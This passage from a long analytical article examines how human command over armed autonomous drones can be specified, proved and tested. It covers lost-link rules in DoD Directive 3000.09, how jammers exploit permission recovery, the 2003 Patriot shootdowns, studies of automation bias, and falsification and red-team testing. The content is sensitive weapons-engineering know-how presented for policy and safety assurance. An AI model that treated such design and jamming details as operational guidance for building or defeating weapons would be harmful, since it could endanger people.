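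The operator can also reopen the road without an acknowledgement. Suppose the release sequence takes up to three seconds and the missile then flies for at most 20 seconds. If the operator sends no more grants and waits 84 seconds, the operator knows that no missile launched under the last grant is still in the air.

Time limits are consistent with the proof about the two flights. The aircraft may continue for up to a minute without a signal, so it may carry on after the operator has sent a recall. After that minute it stops, and may abandon an attack that the operator still wanted. The length of the timer determines when the aircraft switches from risking the first error to risking the second.

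Nuclear forces faced the same choice during the Cold War. The U.S. Strategic Air Command used a procedure first called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". Bombers that took off on alert flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. In principle, a jammer could have turned them back by blocking the order, but letting them continue without one would have risked a nuclear attack that nobody had ordered. Once a crew had a valid order and passed the point, losing contact no longer stopped them, and a ballistic missile had no such point after launch. Nuclear weapons remain an exception in American policy. Horowitz notes that the United States promised in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear use, a promise absent from the directive on autonomous weapons.

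### The clause that disappeared

The first version of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not previously selected.

The rule restricts new targets and does not require the weapon to stop. If the link fails after the operator has picked the truck, the aircraft may go on to attack the truck. The rule is close to being a formula:

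G ( (lost ∧ release(x)) → selected(x) )

Here "lost" means communications are degraded or gone, and selected(x) means an operator has picked target x. The example aircraft meets this rule because its gate requires an authorization for the specific track whether or not the link works.

Three senior officials could approve weapons whose intended use fell outside the 2012 rule. In its comparison of the two versions, Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review.

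The 2023 version drops the rule but keeps much of its effect by defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected, with no exception for lost communications. A drone built to pick its own targets once the link drops has an autonomous mode, and the Department of Defense requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless an exemption applies. The two versions therefore lead to nearly the same result for deliberate designs.

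The 2012 and 2023 texts differ on accidents. Suppose a software fault makes an aircraft switch to the highest-scoring track whenever the link drops. Under the 2012 text, this would violate an explicit design rule, and testers could expose the fault by cutting the link on a range. Under the 2023 text, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the behaviour. The general duty to minimize failures still applies, but it does not specify which behaviour is forbidden. The 2012 text would therefore be more useful to an engineer looking for a property to prove.

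The 2023 version also widened an exemption. The 2012 version let autonomous weapons under human supervision skip senior review if they defended manned installations or platforms against sudden or massed attacks. The newer version adds weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they target only materiel. The supervisor may depend on a radio link to these vehicles. The text does not specify what the weapon must do when that link fails, but its definition of supervised weapons requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon system fails. If jamming counts as such a failure, as the glossary suggests, the weapon can comply while the link is down only by stopping by itself. It isn't clear that the Pentagon reads the definition so strictly.

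Human Rights Watch criticized other changes, including the removal of several references to "control", but did not list the lost-communications rule among its "problematic revisions". A Pentagon official told civil-society groups that one of these references, to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties, was removed "for technical accuracy". This does not explain why the lost-communications rule was also removed.

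### Losing permission quickly, regaining it slowly

Links and sensors often fail for a few seconds and then recover, so a weapon also needs a rule for what happens when conditions improve. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed one in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. The article centers on the *permission state*, the set of actions the software may take at a given moment without fresh human input. Under the proposed rule, the software should withdraw a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and restore it only after the evidence has been good for some time, independent sensors agree, or a human has given new input.

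An enemy can exploit software that restores permission to attack as soon as navigation recovers. Suppose a jammer disrupts the aircraft's navigation for nine seconds out of every ten, and the software permits attacks whenever navigation looks good. The permission switches on and off six times a minute, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping", and the enemy can choose when the aircraft may fire by choosing when to pause the jamming. If the software instead requires 30 seconds of uninterrupted good navigation, the first pulse removes the permission, and it does not return while the pulses continue.

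Engineers can prove such a rule as easily as the other properties of the gate. Let c be the number of seconds for which navigation has been good without interruption. The software sets c to 0 at every bad reading, and the property is

G ( release(x) → c ≥ 30 )

The proof does not establish that 30 seconds is the right number, or that "good" readings are true. An enemy could satisfy the rule by feeding the aircraft smooth but false satellite signals for 30 seconds. Oktenli therefore also wants independent sources to agree and testers to attack the recovery rule itself. The article leaves the numbers to be set for each mission, because a defensive gun facing a massed attack cannot wait as long as a drone loitering near civilians.

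The proposal also ties each permission token to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation solution or the version of the neural network changes before the weapon fires, the token is no longer valid. The earlier repair of the gate tied the token only to the track number.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) develops a similar scheme for software agents. Each change in an agent's authority raises a version number. In one example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which raises the version to 42, and the checkpoint in front of the market rejects the old order. Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, so the results support the software design but not its use on weapons. The scheme also depends on the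 checkpoint having the latest version number. If headquarters changes the aircraft's authority while a jammer blocks the update, the checkpoint on the aircraft still has version 41 and accepts the order. Version numbers work well for changes the aircraft can detect itself, but the timer is still necessary for other changes.

Oktenli considers the objection that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, the enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving full permissions in place "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and recommends that designers instead plan a useful minimum of functions for degraded conditions. The aircraft could lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow the target, relay data or return to a set area. Some classes of target could remain open to attack if several independent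 onboard sensors agree, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside.

This reply is only partly convincing. An aircraft that keeps watching the road under jamming is more useful than one that flies home, but the launcher on the road is still safe from it. The proof about the two flights shows that this is unavoidable, because any weapon that treats silence as a recall lets a jammer recall it. Continuous jamming does put the enemy's jammer at risk, since a steady transmitter is easier to find than an intermittent one. Exempting certain targets would shrink the sanctuary, but it would also let the weapon attack during silence, which somebody has to authorize beforehand.

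### Authorizing before launch

A gun's operator cannot call back a shell in flight, so the operator judges the target before firing and accepts that the scene may change before the shell lands. On one view, a weapon that attacks during a communications blackout continues this practice, and human command consists of a well-informed decision before launch. Horowitz argues that talk of humans in the loop falsely implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. Horowitz adds that American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, where a weapon that depends on its link might be useless.

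Corbett describes what such an authorization could contain. The Army already gives its soldiers a "commander's intent", which states the desired end state and the key tasks in case they lose contact. A drone could carry a simplified version that ranks the enemy systems to look for and lists the areas to search. In Corbett's fictional example, jamming cuts off a group of reconnaissance drones. Each searches its areas, finds a listed system and estimates its coordinates. It then flies back towards the place where it lost the link until it can report, and other units fire on the target. The drone's orders for a blackout authorize it to search but not to attack, so a human still decides whether to fire, though the flight back delays that decision.

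In Ukraine, both sides already use weapons that attack without a link. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand, but neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch to the target. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, August 2026) cited Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, on drones that can complete their mission after Russian jamming has cut them off. A link is easiest to lose on the final approach, because the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers.

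If the operator picks the vehicle on the screen before the link fails, this *terminal guidance* is authorized only for that target and the remaining seconds of flight. Both versions of the Pentagon's directive would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous. The weakness is that the network may switch to another vehicle, as in the example of the lorry under the bridge, and nobody can correct it.

Other weapons seem to have no link at all. *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes a Russian strike drone that hit a Ukrainian facility. The wreck had a camera and an onboard computer but lacked the usual antenna for operator control. Unless the drone had some other receiver, nobody could have recalled it after launch, though the missing antenna doesn't show how it chose its target. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses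 Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block Shahed drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio, while autonomous ones still strike the city. Both reports rely on the same Ukrainian adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov.

These accounts are good evidence that attacks can succeed under jamming, but much weaker evidence that the weapons hit the targets their operators chose. Showing that would require records of both the intended and the actual targets. The enemy can also use decoys, which LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses along with reasons why jamming may lose its effect on AI guidance. A decoy can mislead that guidance when no human can check the image.

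The comparison with artillery depends on how long the authorization lasts. Suppose vehicles turn onto the road at random, one every ten minutes on average. The table gives the chance that at least one new vehicle appears before the authorization ends.

| Length of authorization | Added by a clock error of 100 parts per million | Chance of a new vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.002 s | 3% |
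| 1 minute | 0.006 s | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 0.06 s | 63% |
| 4 hours | 1.4 s | almost 100% |

The clock error hardly matters, however long the authorization lasts. The same proof shows that a gate can enforce a four-hour limit as reliably as a one-minute limit. The scene usually stays the same during a 20-second authorization, but an operator who authorizes an attack for four hours relies on the neural network to distinguish the target from every vehicle that arrives later, and no proof shows that it will.

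Commanders can reduce this reliance by choosing where to use long authorizations. Horowitz suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is, and expects an autonomous tank to need a large degree of human oversight because it could meet so many different situations and targets. A four-hour authorization over open sea where only enemy warships sail may be narrower in practice than a ten-minute authorization over a road with a bus route.

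## The human operator as part of the system

A one-minute authorization leaves less for the neural network to decide than a four-hour one, but it gives the operator more work, because keeping a single attack authorized may take three approvals a minute. Engineers can prove that every approval was signed, recent and tied to the track the missile is following, but they cannot prove that the operator thought about each decision.

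Suppose one operator studies the picture for 15 seconds, recognizes launch tubes and presses the button, while another chats with a colleague for 15 seconds and then presses it. The gate receives the same signed message in both cases, so it has to act the same way, as with the two jammed flights, and evidence about the operators' judgment has to come from studying people.

### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a U.S. Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot air-defence missile at a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's operators were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query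 that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The radar track met all the criteria for a hostile missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and fired under their self-defence rules.

People with the authority to fire decided to fire, so the launch would have satisfied a human-command invariant. The British inquiry found causes that such an invariant would not cover. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they saw little of the surrounding air traffic. If they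 had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In a second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had taken for a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, so the two mistakes made up 18% of them. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

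The same record looks excellent when measured per sortie. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1. With so few real targets, even rare errors account for a large share of the engagements. An operator needs to know how often a "hostile" symbol is wrong, and that depends on how many harmless objects the radar detects. The same problem arises when identifying rocket launchers on a road where buses greatly outnumber them.

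The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack but suited this war badly. Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, puts much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Designers had gradually automated functions and left the rest to the crew without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but this finding never reached operator training. The Army's own inquiry criticized that training as "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

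Both the Board and Hawley recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that soldiers must make the final decision to fire, and that uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation does not count as making that decision.

### Following wrong advice

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is *algorithm aversion*. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

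People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice. But these figures measure reliance rather than error, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the trials in which it was wrong (95% CI 4.4–12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the civilians (95% CI 15.0–21.3%). These figures are adjusted for differences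 such as practice scores.

The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI, had military training and were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Statistical adjustment cannot fully separate these influences. The survey also earned a cadet only 0.1% of a course grade, so the stakes were far lower than in combat.

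The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this count seems to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch were counted as averse to algorithms. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The analysis includes 516, so it can hardly have left out the trials in which cadet and AI agreed.

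Real aversion to automation can still cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible only if the description is accurate, and in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the example aircraft's operator sees the network's box and label from the start. A console could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the operator has classified the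 vehicle, which would add a few seconds.

A more accurate network may not reduce wrong approvals. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one proposal in 100 is wrong and the operator approves 8.3% of the wrong ones, the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, the operator will approve about eight wrong proposals in every 10,000. If a new network is wrong only once in 1,000 but the operator approves everything without checking, that number rises to ten.

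### More proposals than time to check

In the 2026 war with Iran, according to reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, U.S. Central Command used an AI-assisted targeting system called Maven to give commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. Its forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), whose witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. The hearing notice listed the erosion of meaningful human control among the growing concerns. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports a warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

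Testimony of this kind is a warning and not a measurement of how long operators look or how often they err. The underlying problem is easy to calculate, though. If the software proposes one target a minute and a careful check takes 90 seconds, one operator can check 40 of the 60 proposals that arrive in an hour. The other 20 must wait, lapse or go through on a quicker look. In general, n operators can keep up only if

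n ≥ (proposals per minute) × (minutes per check)

which here gives 1.5, so the job needs two people.

The time-limited authorization also puts pressure on the operator. The aircraft starts its 60-second timer when it sends its random number to the ground station, so if the operator sees the picture only then, thinking time counts against the 60 seconds. After 45 seconds of thought, at most 15 remain, and the missile's start-up sequence takes three of them. The operator could instead study the picture before requesting the random number. The proof would still guarantee that the button press was recent, but the operator might have last looked at the road ten minutes earlier. To prevent this, the console could also refuse to sign a grant if the picture on the screen is more than a few seconds old.

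### Models with a person in them

Formal methods can find some of the situations in which an operator is likely to make a mistake. One is *mode confusion*, in which a machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as state machines. A model checker then searches for sequences of events after which the two do not match.

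Suppose the example aircraft gets an extra mode for defending a convoy, in which it fires unless the operator objects. The operator believes that this mode ends when the convoy leaves the area, but in the software only a switch on the console ends it. Each state below gives the machine's mode first and the operator's belief second:

- At the start: (ask first, ask first)
- The operator turns the switch: (fire unless stopped, fire unless stopped)
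- The convoy leaves: (fire unless stopped, ask first)

The model checker reports this path as a violation of G ( mode = belief ). If a proposal appears now and the operator stays silent to refuse it, the aircraft fires. Engineers could make the mode end when the convoy leaves, or make the console show the mode and require the operator to confirm it.

Researchers have applied similar modelling to a simulator flight in which a crew using the autopilot climbed above its cleared altitude. The model checker found the same sequence of human and machine actions that the simulator had recorded. But the check covers only the operator belief written into the model. An operator who trained on last year's software, or who is tired and forgets the switch, has a different belief.

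Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, used AGREE, the tool from the HACMS project, to model the pilot of an air taxi as a component with a contract. A software copilot compares the positions from satellite navigation, a laser scanner and an inertial unit. If one differs from the other two, the copilot warns the pilot and recommends a different sensor, but the pilot decides whether to switch. The team proved, among other properties, that the aircraft keeps using the current sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. This holds even when the pilot is wrong and the aircraft flies on with a false position.

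The proof holds only if both the copilot and the pilot meet their requirements. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because engineers cannot impose requirements on a person the way they can on a program. The pilot's main requirement is to answer every warning with "agree" or "disagree" at the next step of the model.

The paper leaves late and missing answers from the pilot to future work, but its rules imply what would happen. Another proved property is that if an unreliable sensor is in use, at least one of three explanations applies: the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just failed, or no reliable sensor was available. Suppose satellite navigation fails, the other two sensors work, and the pilot is too busy to answer. The copilot may switch sensors only if the pilot agrees, so the bad sensor stays in use. Within a few steps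 none of the three explanations applies, so the property is false even though the software has worked as specified.

The authorization gate copes better with silence, because it then holds fire. Its weakness is a mistaken "yes".

Modelling the pilot was still useful. Simulation and formal analysis together revealed nine errors, and in two of them the copilot missed a decision that the pilot had made. In a weapon system, the missed decision could be an operator's order to abort.

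An interface can also enforce some assumptions about people. In the air taxi, the display could disable the button for aborting a landing whenever the aircraft is not landing. A weapon's console could disable the approve button until the picture has been on the screen for five seconds, but this delay would not ensure that the operator looked at the picture. Showing the operator more information may not help. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that displays meant to explain an AI's conclusions add complexity that can itself compromise human control.

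### Fifty problems before a test flight

Nobody can write every human error into a state machine, so safety engineers also analyze systems through structured discussion. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, experts draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they ask what happens if it is missing, unsafe in the circumstances, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time. For example, an operator's abort command could fail to arrive, or could arrive halfway through the missile's start-up sequence.

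The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems cites a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team applied the method after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some procedures for handing control from the network to a person or back were ambiguous, which can briefly leave neither of them flying the aircraft, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover to a human safe was potentially unsafe.

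This is strong evidence that the standard reviews had missed a lot, at least for this aircraft. It does not show how many issues remained, because the method has no clear point at which the search is complete, as a model checker does once it has checked every reachable state. Results also depend heavily on the experts involved, according to the guidebook. The 49 changes were to procedures, so they work only if people follow them.

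### Measuring the operator

Testers cannot observe judgment directly, but they can measure behaviour that depends on it. Response time is the easiest to measure. An operator who approves each proposal after one second has not had time to check it. A slow response proves much less, because the operator may have spent the time chatting with a colleague.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This could catch someone who has begun to approve everything, but only if wrong proposals are common enough. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a perfectly attentive operator has an 82% chance of approving 200 in a row (0.999²⁰⁰), so such a run is weak evidence that an operator has stopped checking.

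Testers can tell the two apart by planting wrong proposals in an exercise. The rate of correct refusals is then

correct refusals = (wrong proposals refused) / (wrong proposals shown)

An operator who refuses every proposal catches 100% of the wrong ones, so testers also need to measure how often the operator refuses a proposal that was right. They should also vary how often wrong proposals appear, because an operator who catches nine out of ten when half of all proposals are wrong may catch far fewer when a wrong one comes once a week.

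Testers can measure an operator's understanding of the system's state by pausing a simulation and asking questions. The Department of Defense guidebook divides this understanding into perception, comprehension and projection. For the example aircraft, testers could ask which vehicle is track 7, whether the authorization still covers it, and what the aircraft will do if the link fails now. They can then compare the answers with the computer's log. Wrong answers about the current mode are direct evidence of mode confusion. The answers can also replace the operator beliefs assumed in a model like Rushby's.

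All of these measurements describe particular people under particular conditions. The guidebook cautions that such methods assume human responses are predictable and carry over to other situations, which may not be true under stress. Operators usually know when they are in an exercise, and may look harder for a planted bus than for a real one at the end of a night shift.

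## Searching for violations with adversarial tests

Deliberately showing an operator wrong proposals is a simple form of *adversarial testing*, in which people or algorithms look for conditions that make a system fail. To test the machine this way, testers list everything they can vary, such as the wind or the moment the link drops, and search for a combination that violates one of the command formulas. A true-or-false result doesn't help them choose which combination to try next, so engineers convert the formula into a number that measures how far a run was from a violation and use an optimizer to reduce it.

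### How close a run came

The number is called the *robustness* of the formula, written ρ. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard definition. For a comparison such as "speed ≤ 120", the robustness is the margin, 120 − speed. Longer formulas follow these rules:

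- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ), and ρ(φ ∨ ψ) is the larger.
- ρ(G φ) is the smallest value of ρ(φ) at any time in the run.
- ρ(F≤d φ) at time t is the largest value of ρ(φ) between t and t + d.

A plain yes-or-no statement, such as "an abort has arrived", counts as +∞ when it is true and −∞ when it is false.

The abort formula G ( abort → F≤d off ) means the same as G ( ¬abort ∨ F≤d off ). At a tick without an abort, ¬abort is +∞, so that tick never determines the minimum. This leaves

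ρ = min over every abort time t of ( max of ρ(off) between t and t + d )

Suppose d is 2 seconds and the gate is off when the voltage v in the firing circuit is at most 2 volts, so ρ(off) = 2 − v. In run A the gate reacts to the abort immediately, while in run B its processor is busy for half a second.

| Seconds after the abort | Run A, volts | Run A, 2 − v | Run B, volts | Run B, 2 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
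| 0 | 24 | −22 | 24 | −22 |
| 0.5 | 14 | −12 | 24 | −22 |
| 1.0 | 8 | −6 | 14 | −12 |
| 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 8 | −6 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 4 | −2 |

The largest value in run A is +0.5, so the run passes by half a volt. In run B it is −2, which is a violation. A pass/fail test would show only that run A passed, but a margin of +0.5 is small enough to give a tester reason to try a slightly busier processor.

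Engineers could also measure the margin in seconds. If the voltage falls in a straight line between readings, run A reaches 2 volts after 1.9 seconds and passes by 0.1 seconds, while run B is 0.4 seconds late. The choice of unit matters when a formula combines several quantities. The limits formula compares a time with a deadline and a position with a boundary, then takes the smaller margin. With 50 seconds left and 40 metres inside the boundary, the smaller number is 40 if the engineer measures distance in metres, but 0.04 if the engineer uses kilometres. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe a tool called ForeSee, built to handle this scale problem.

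For some formulas, robustness gives the optimizer very little guidance. The abort formula has a robustness of +∞ in any run without an abort, which is another form of the vacuous truth described in the second section, so testers have to put an abort in every run. The release formula depends on whether a signature is valid, and validity has no degrees, so robustness can't show how close an invalid signature came to being accepted. Robustness is useful mainly for testing the parts of the aircraft where physical quantities and timing matter, and proofs about the gate's software don't cover those parts.

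### Falsification

*Falsification* is the search for a run with negative robustness. A falsifier takes a simulator, a formula and the permitted range of each input. It chooses inputs, runs the simulator, calculates the robustness ρ and uses the result to choose the next inputs. It stops when ρ drops below zero or the budget runs out.

In a standard test problem, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Ten numbers set the throttle at seven points and the brake at three, spaced evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the time limit, so ρ is +0.42. The throttle is easing off by 20 seconds because the simulator draws a smooth curve from the third point to the fourth. Full throttle throughout raises the peak to 120.2, so ρ is −0.21.

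Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, as the optimizer. Besides the numbers, they gave it the names of the inputs and outputs and the moment when each run came closest to a violation. It matched or beat the best specialized tool on 14 of 21 requirements from a yearly competition. For six requirements, it found a violation with its first simulation every time, because it could use the names to infer, for example, that full throttle makes a car go fast.

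The table compares it with random sampling and with FReaK, a tool that learns a simplified model of the system and calculates which input should come closest to a violation. Each method had ten attempts, and all ten succeeded unless the table gives another number. The figures are the average number of simulations in successful attempts.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
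| Car's speed limit (AT1) | never found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Gear changes (AT54) | 932 (3 of 10) | 2.4 | never found |
| Neural network controller (NN) | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97 (1 of 10) |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance (F16) | never found | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steam condenser (SC) | never found | 45.1 | never found |

The language model was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, against 1,500 for the others, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. The results for random sampling show that a system can pass many tests and still violate a requirement. On six of the 21 requirements, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, although all six are false. One of the six is the F-16 problem, a simulated benchmark and not the system in service, where FReaK found a violation with a single simulation.

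Optimizers can also miss violations, because robustness can jump and have many low points. A search that always moves downhill may settle at a low point that is still above zero. One remedy is to reward novelty as well as low robustness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a falsifier for neural network controllers that also keeps inputs which improve its coverage of the network's behaviour, even if they don't lower the robustness. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the hardest tasks and, if these expose nothing, spreading tests evenly over the input space.

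Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, tested a formula with the same shape as the abort rule:

G ( battery_low ∧ airborne → F≤Δ deployed )

A drone with a nearly empty battery must release its parachute within Δ seconds. The simulated controller had a fault modelled on one in real drone software. It released the parachute only within a band of altitudes, for example between 60 and 80 metres, even in an emergency, when that restriction should not have applied. The search found violations in 80 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 after a repair. The 40% rate does not measure how often the fault would appear in flight, because the search was designed to steer towards it. An armed aircraft could have a similar fault if, say, a sensible rule against changing modes at low altitude also blocked an abort.

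### Likely failures and rare ones

Falsification can find failures that are too unlikely to matter much. For example, a simulated gust of 200 kilometres per hour will push almost any small aircraft out of its corridor. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) write in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that the method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how probable each disturbance is.

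The search chooses a disturbance at every time step and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. A run that ends without a failure gets a prohibitive penalty. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable one found. Suppose the example aircraft leaves its corridor either after one gust with a probability of one in a billion, or after four moderate gusts in a row with a probability of one in 50 each. If the two runs are otherwise equally likely, the second is 160 times as probable:

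(1/50)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁹

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances. It estimates how good each branch is by simulating runs to the end, then simulates more runs on promising branches without abandoning the others. The method only has to choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and doesn't require access to the simulator's internals, so it suits large systems that are hard to inspect.

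The team applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu and its 45 networks, and gave the results to the developers. The tests covered encounters involving two or three aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team also compared ACAS X with the older system it was to replace, looking for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The same comparison would suit an armed force that retrains its target-recognition network every month, because the failures that matter most after an update are those the previous version did not have.

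*Rare-event simulation* estimates how often failures happen. Suppose an abort takes effect too late only if three independent delays coincide, each with a chance of 1 in 100 per patrol. That happens once in a million patrols, so an ordinary simulation needs about a million runs to see it once. *Importance sampling* makes each delay occur in half of the runs and then corrects for having done so. One run in eight now fails, and each failure counts as only

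(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

of a failure. Out of 8,000 runs, about 1,000 fail, and 1,000 × 0.000008 / 8,000 is again one in a million. The *cross-entropy method* finds suitable artificial rates automatically by running a batch, picking out the runs that came closest to failure, and shifting the rates towards them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these methods find rare events faster than plain sampling, but point out that they ignore the step-by-step structure of a run, which a tree search can use.

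Both approaches need believable probabilities. Those exist for wind and perhaps for component delays, but not for an enemy. Like the person with the tarpaulins, an enemy can make an error that would otherwise occur in one picture in 10,000 occur in every picture. In a test of the armed aircraft, it would make sense to let the optimizer choose the enemy's actions freely and apply probabilities only to the weather and the hardware.

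### What people find

A *red team* is a group of people with permission to act as the enemy. It can find faults outside the space that a search algorithm has been given. For example, a simulator might model wind, link losses and processor delays but not the ground crew's test connector. No search of that simulator will reveal that the connector leads to the firing circuit, but a person with the wiring diagram may notice it in an afternoon. The HACMS attackers got into the Little Bird helicopter in a similar way, through faults in components that its manufacturer had bought from others.

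People can also question the formula. When the missile destroyed the fuel lorry that had inherited the number 7, every command formula held and a falsifier would have reported a wide margin, but anyone watching the video would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

A red team makes few attempts, and its results depend on who is in it. It can rarely repeat an attack 500 times with small variations to find out where the danger begins. Red teaming and automated search in a simulator work well in sequence. When a red team finds a new weakness, engineers can add it to the simulator as another variable and run the optimizer over it.

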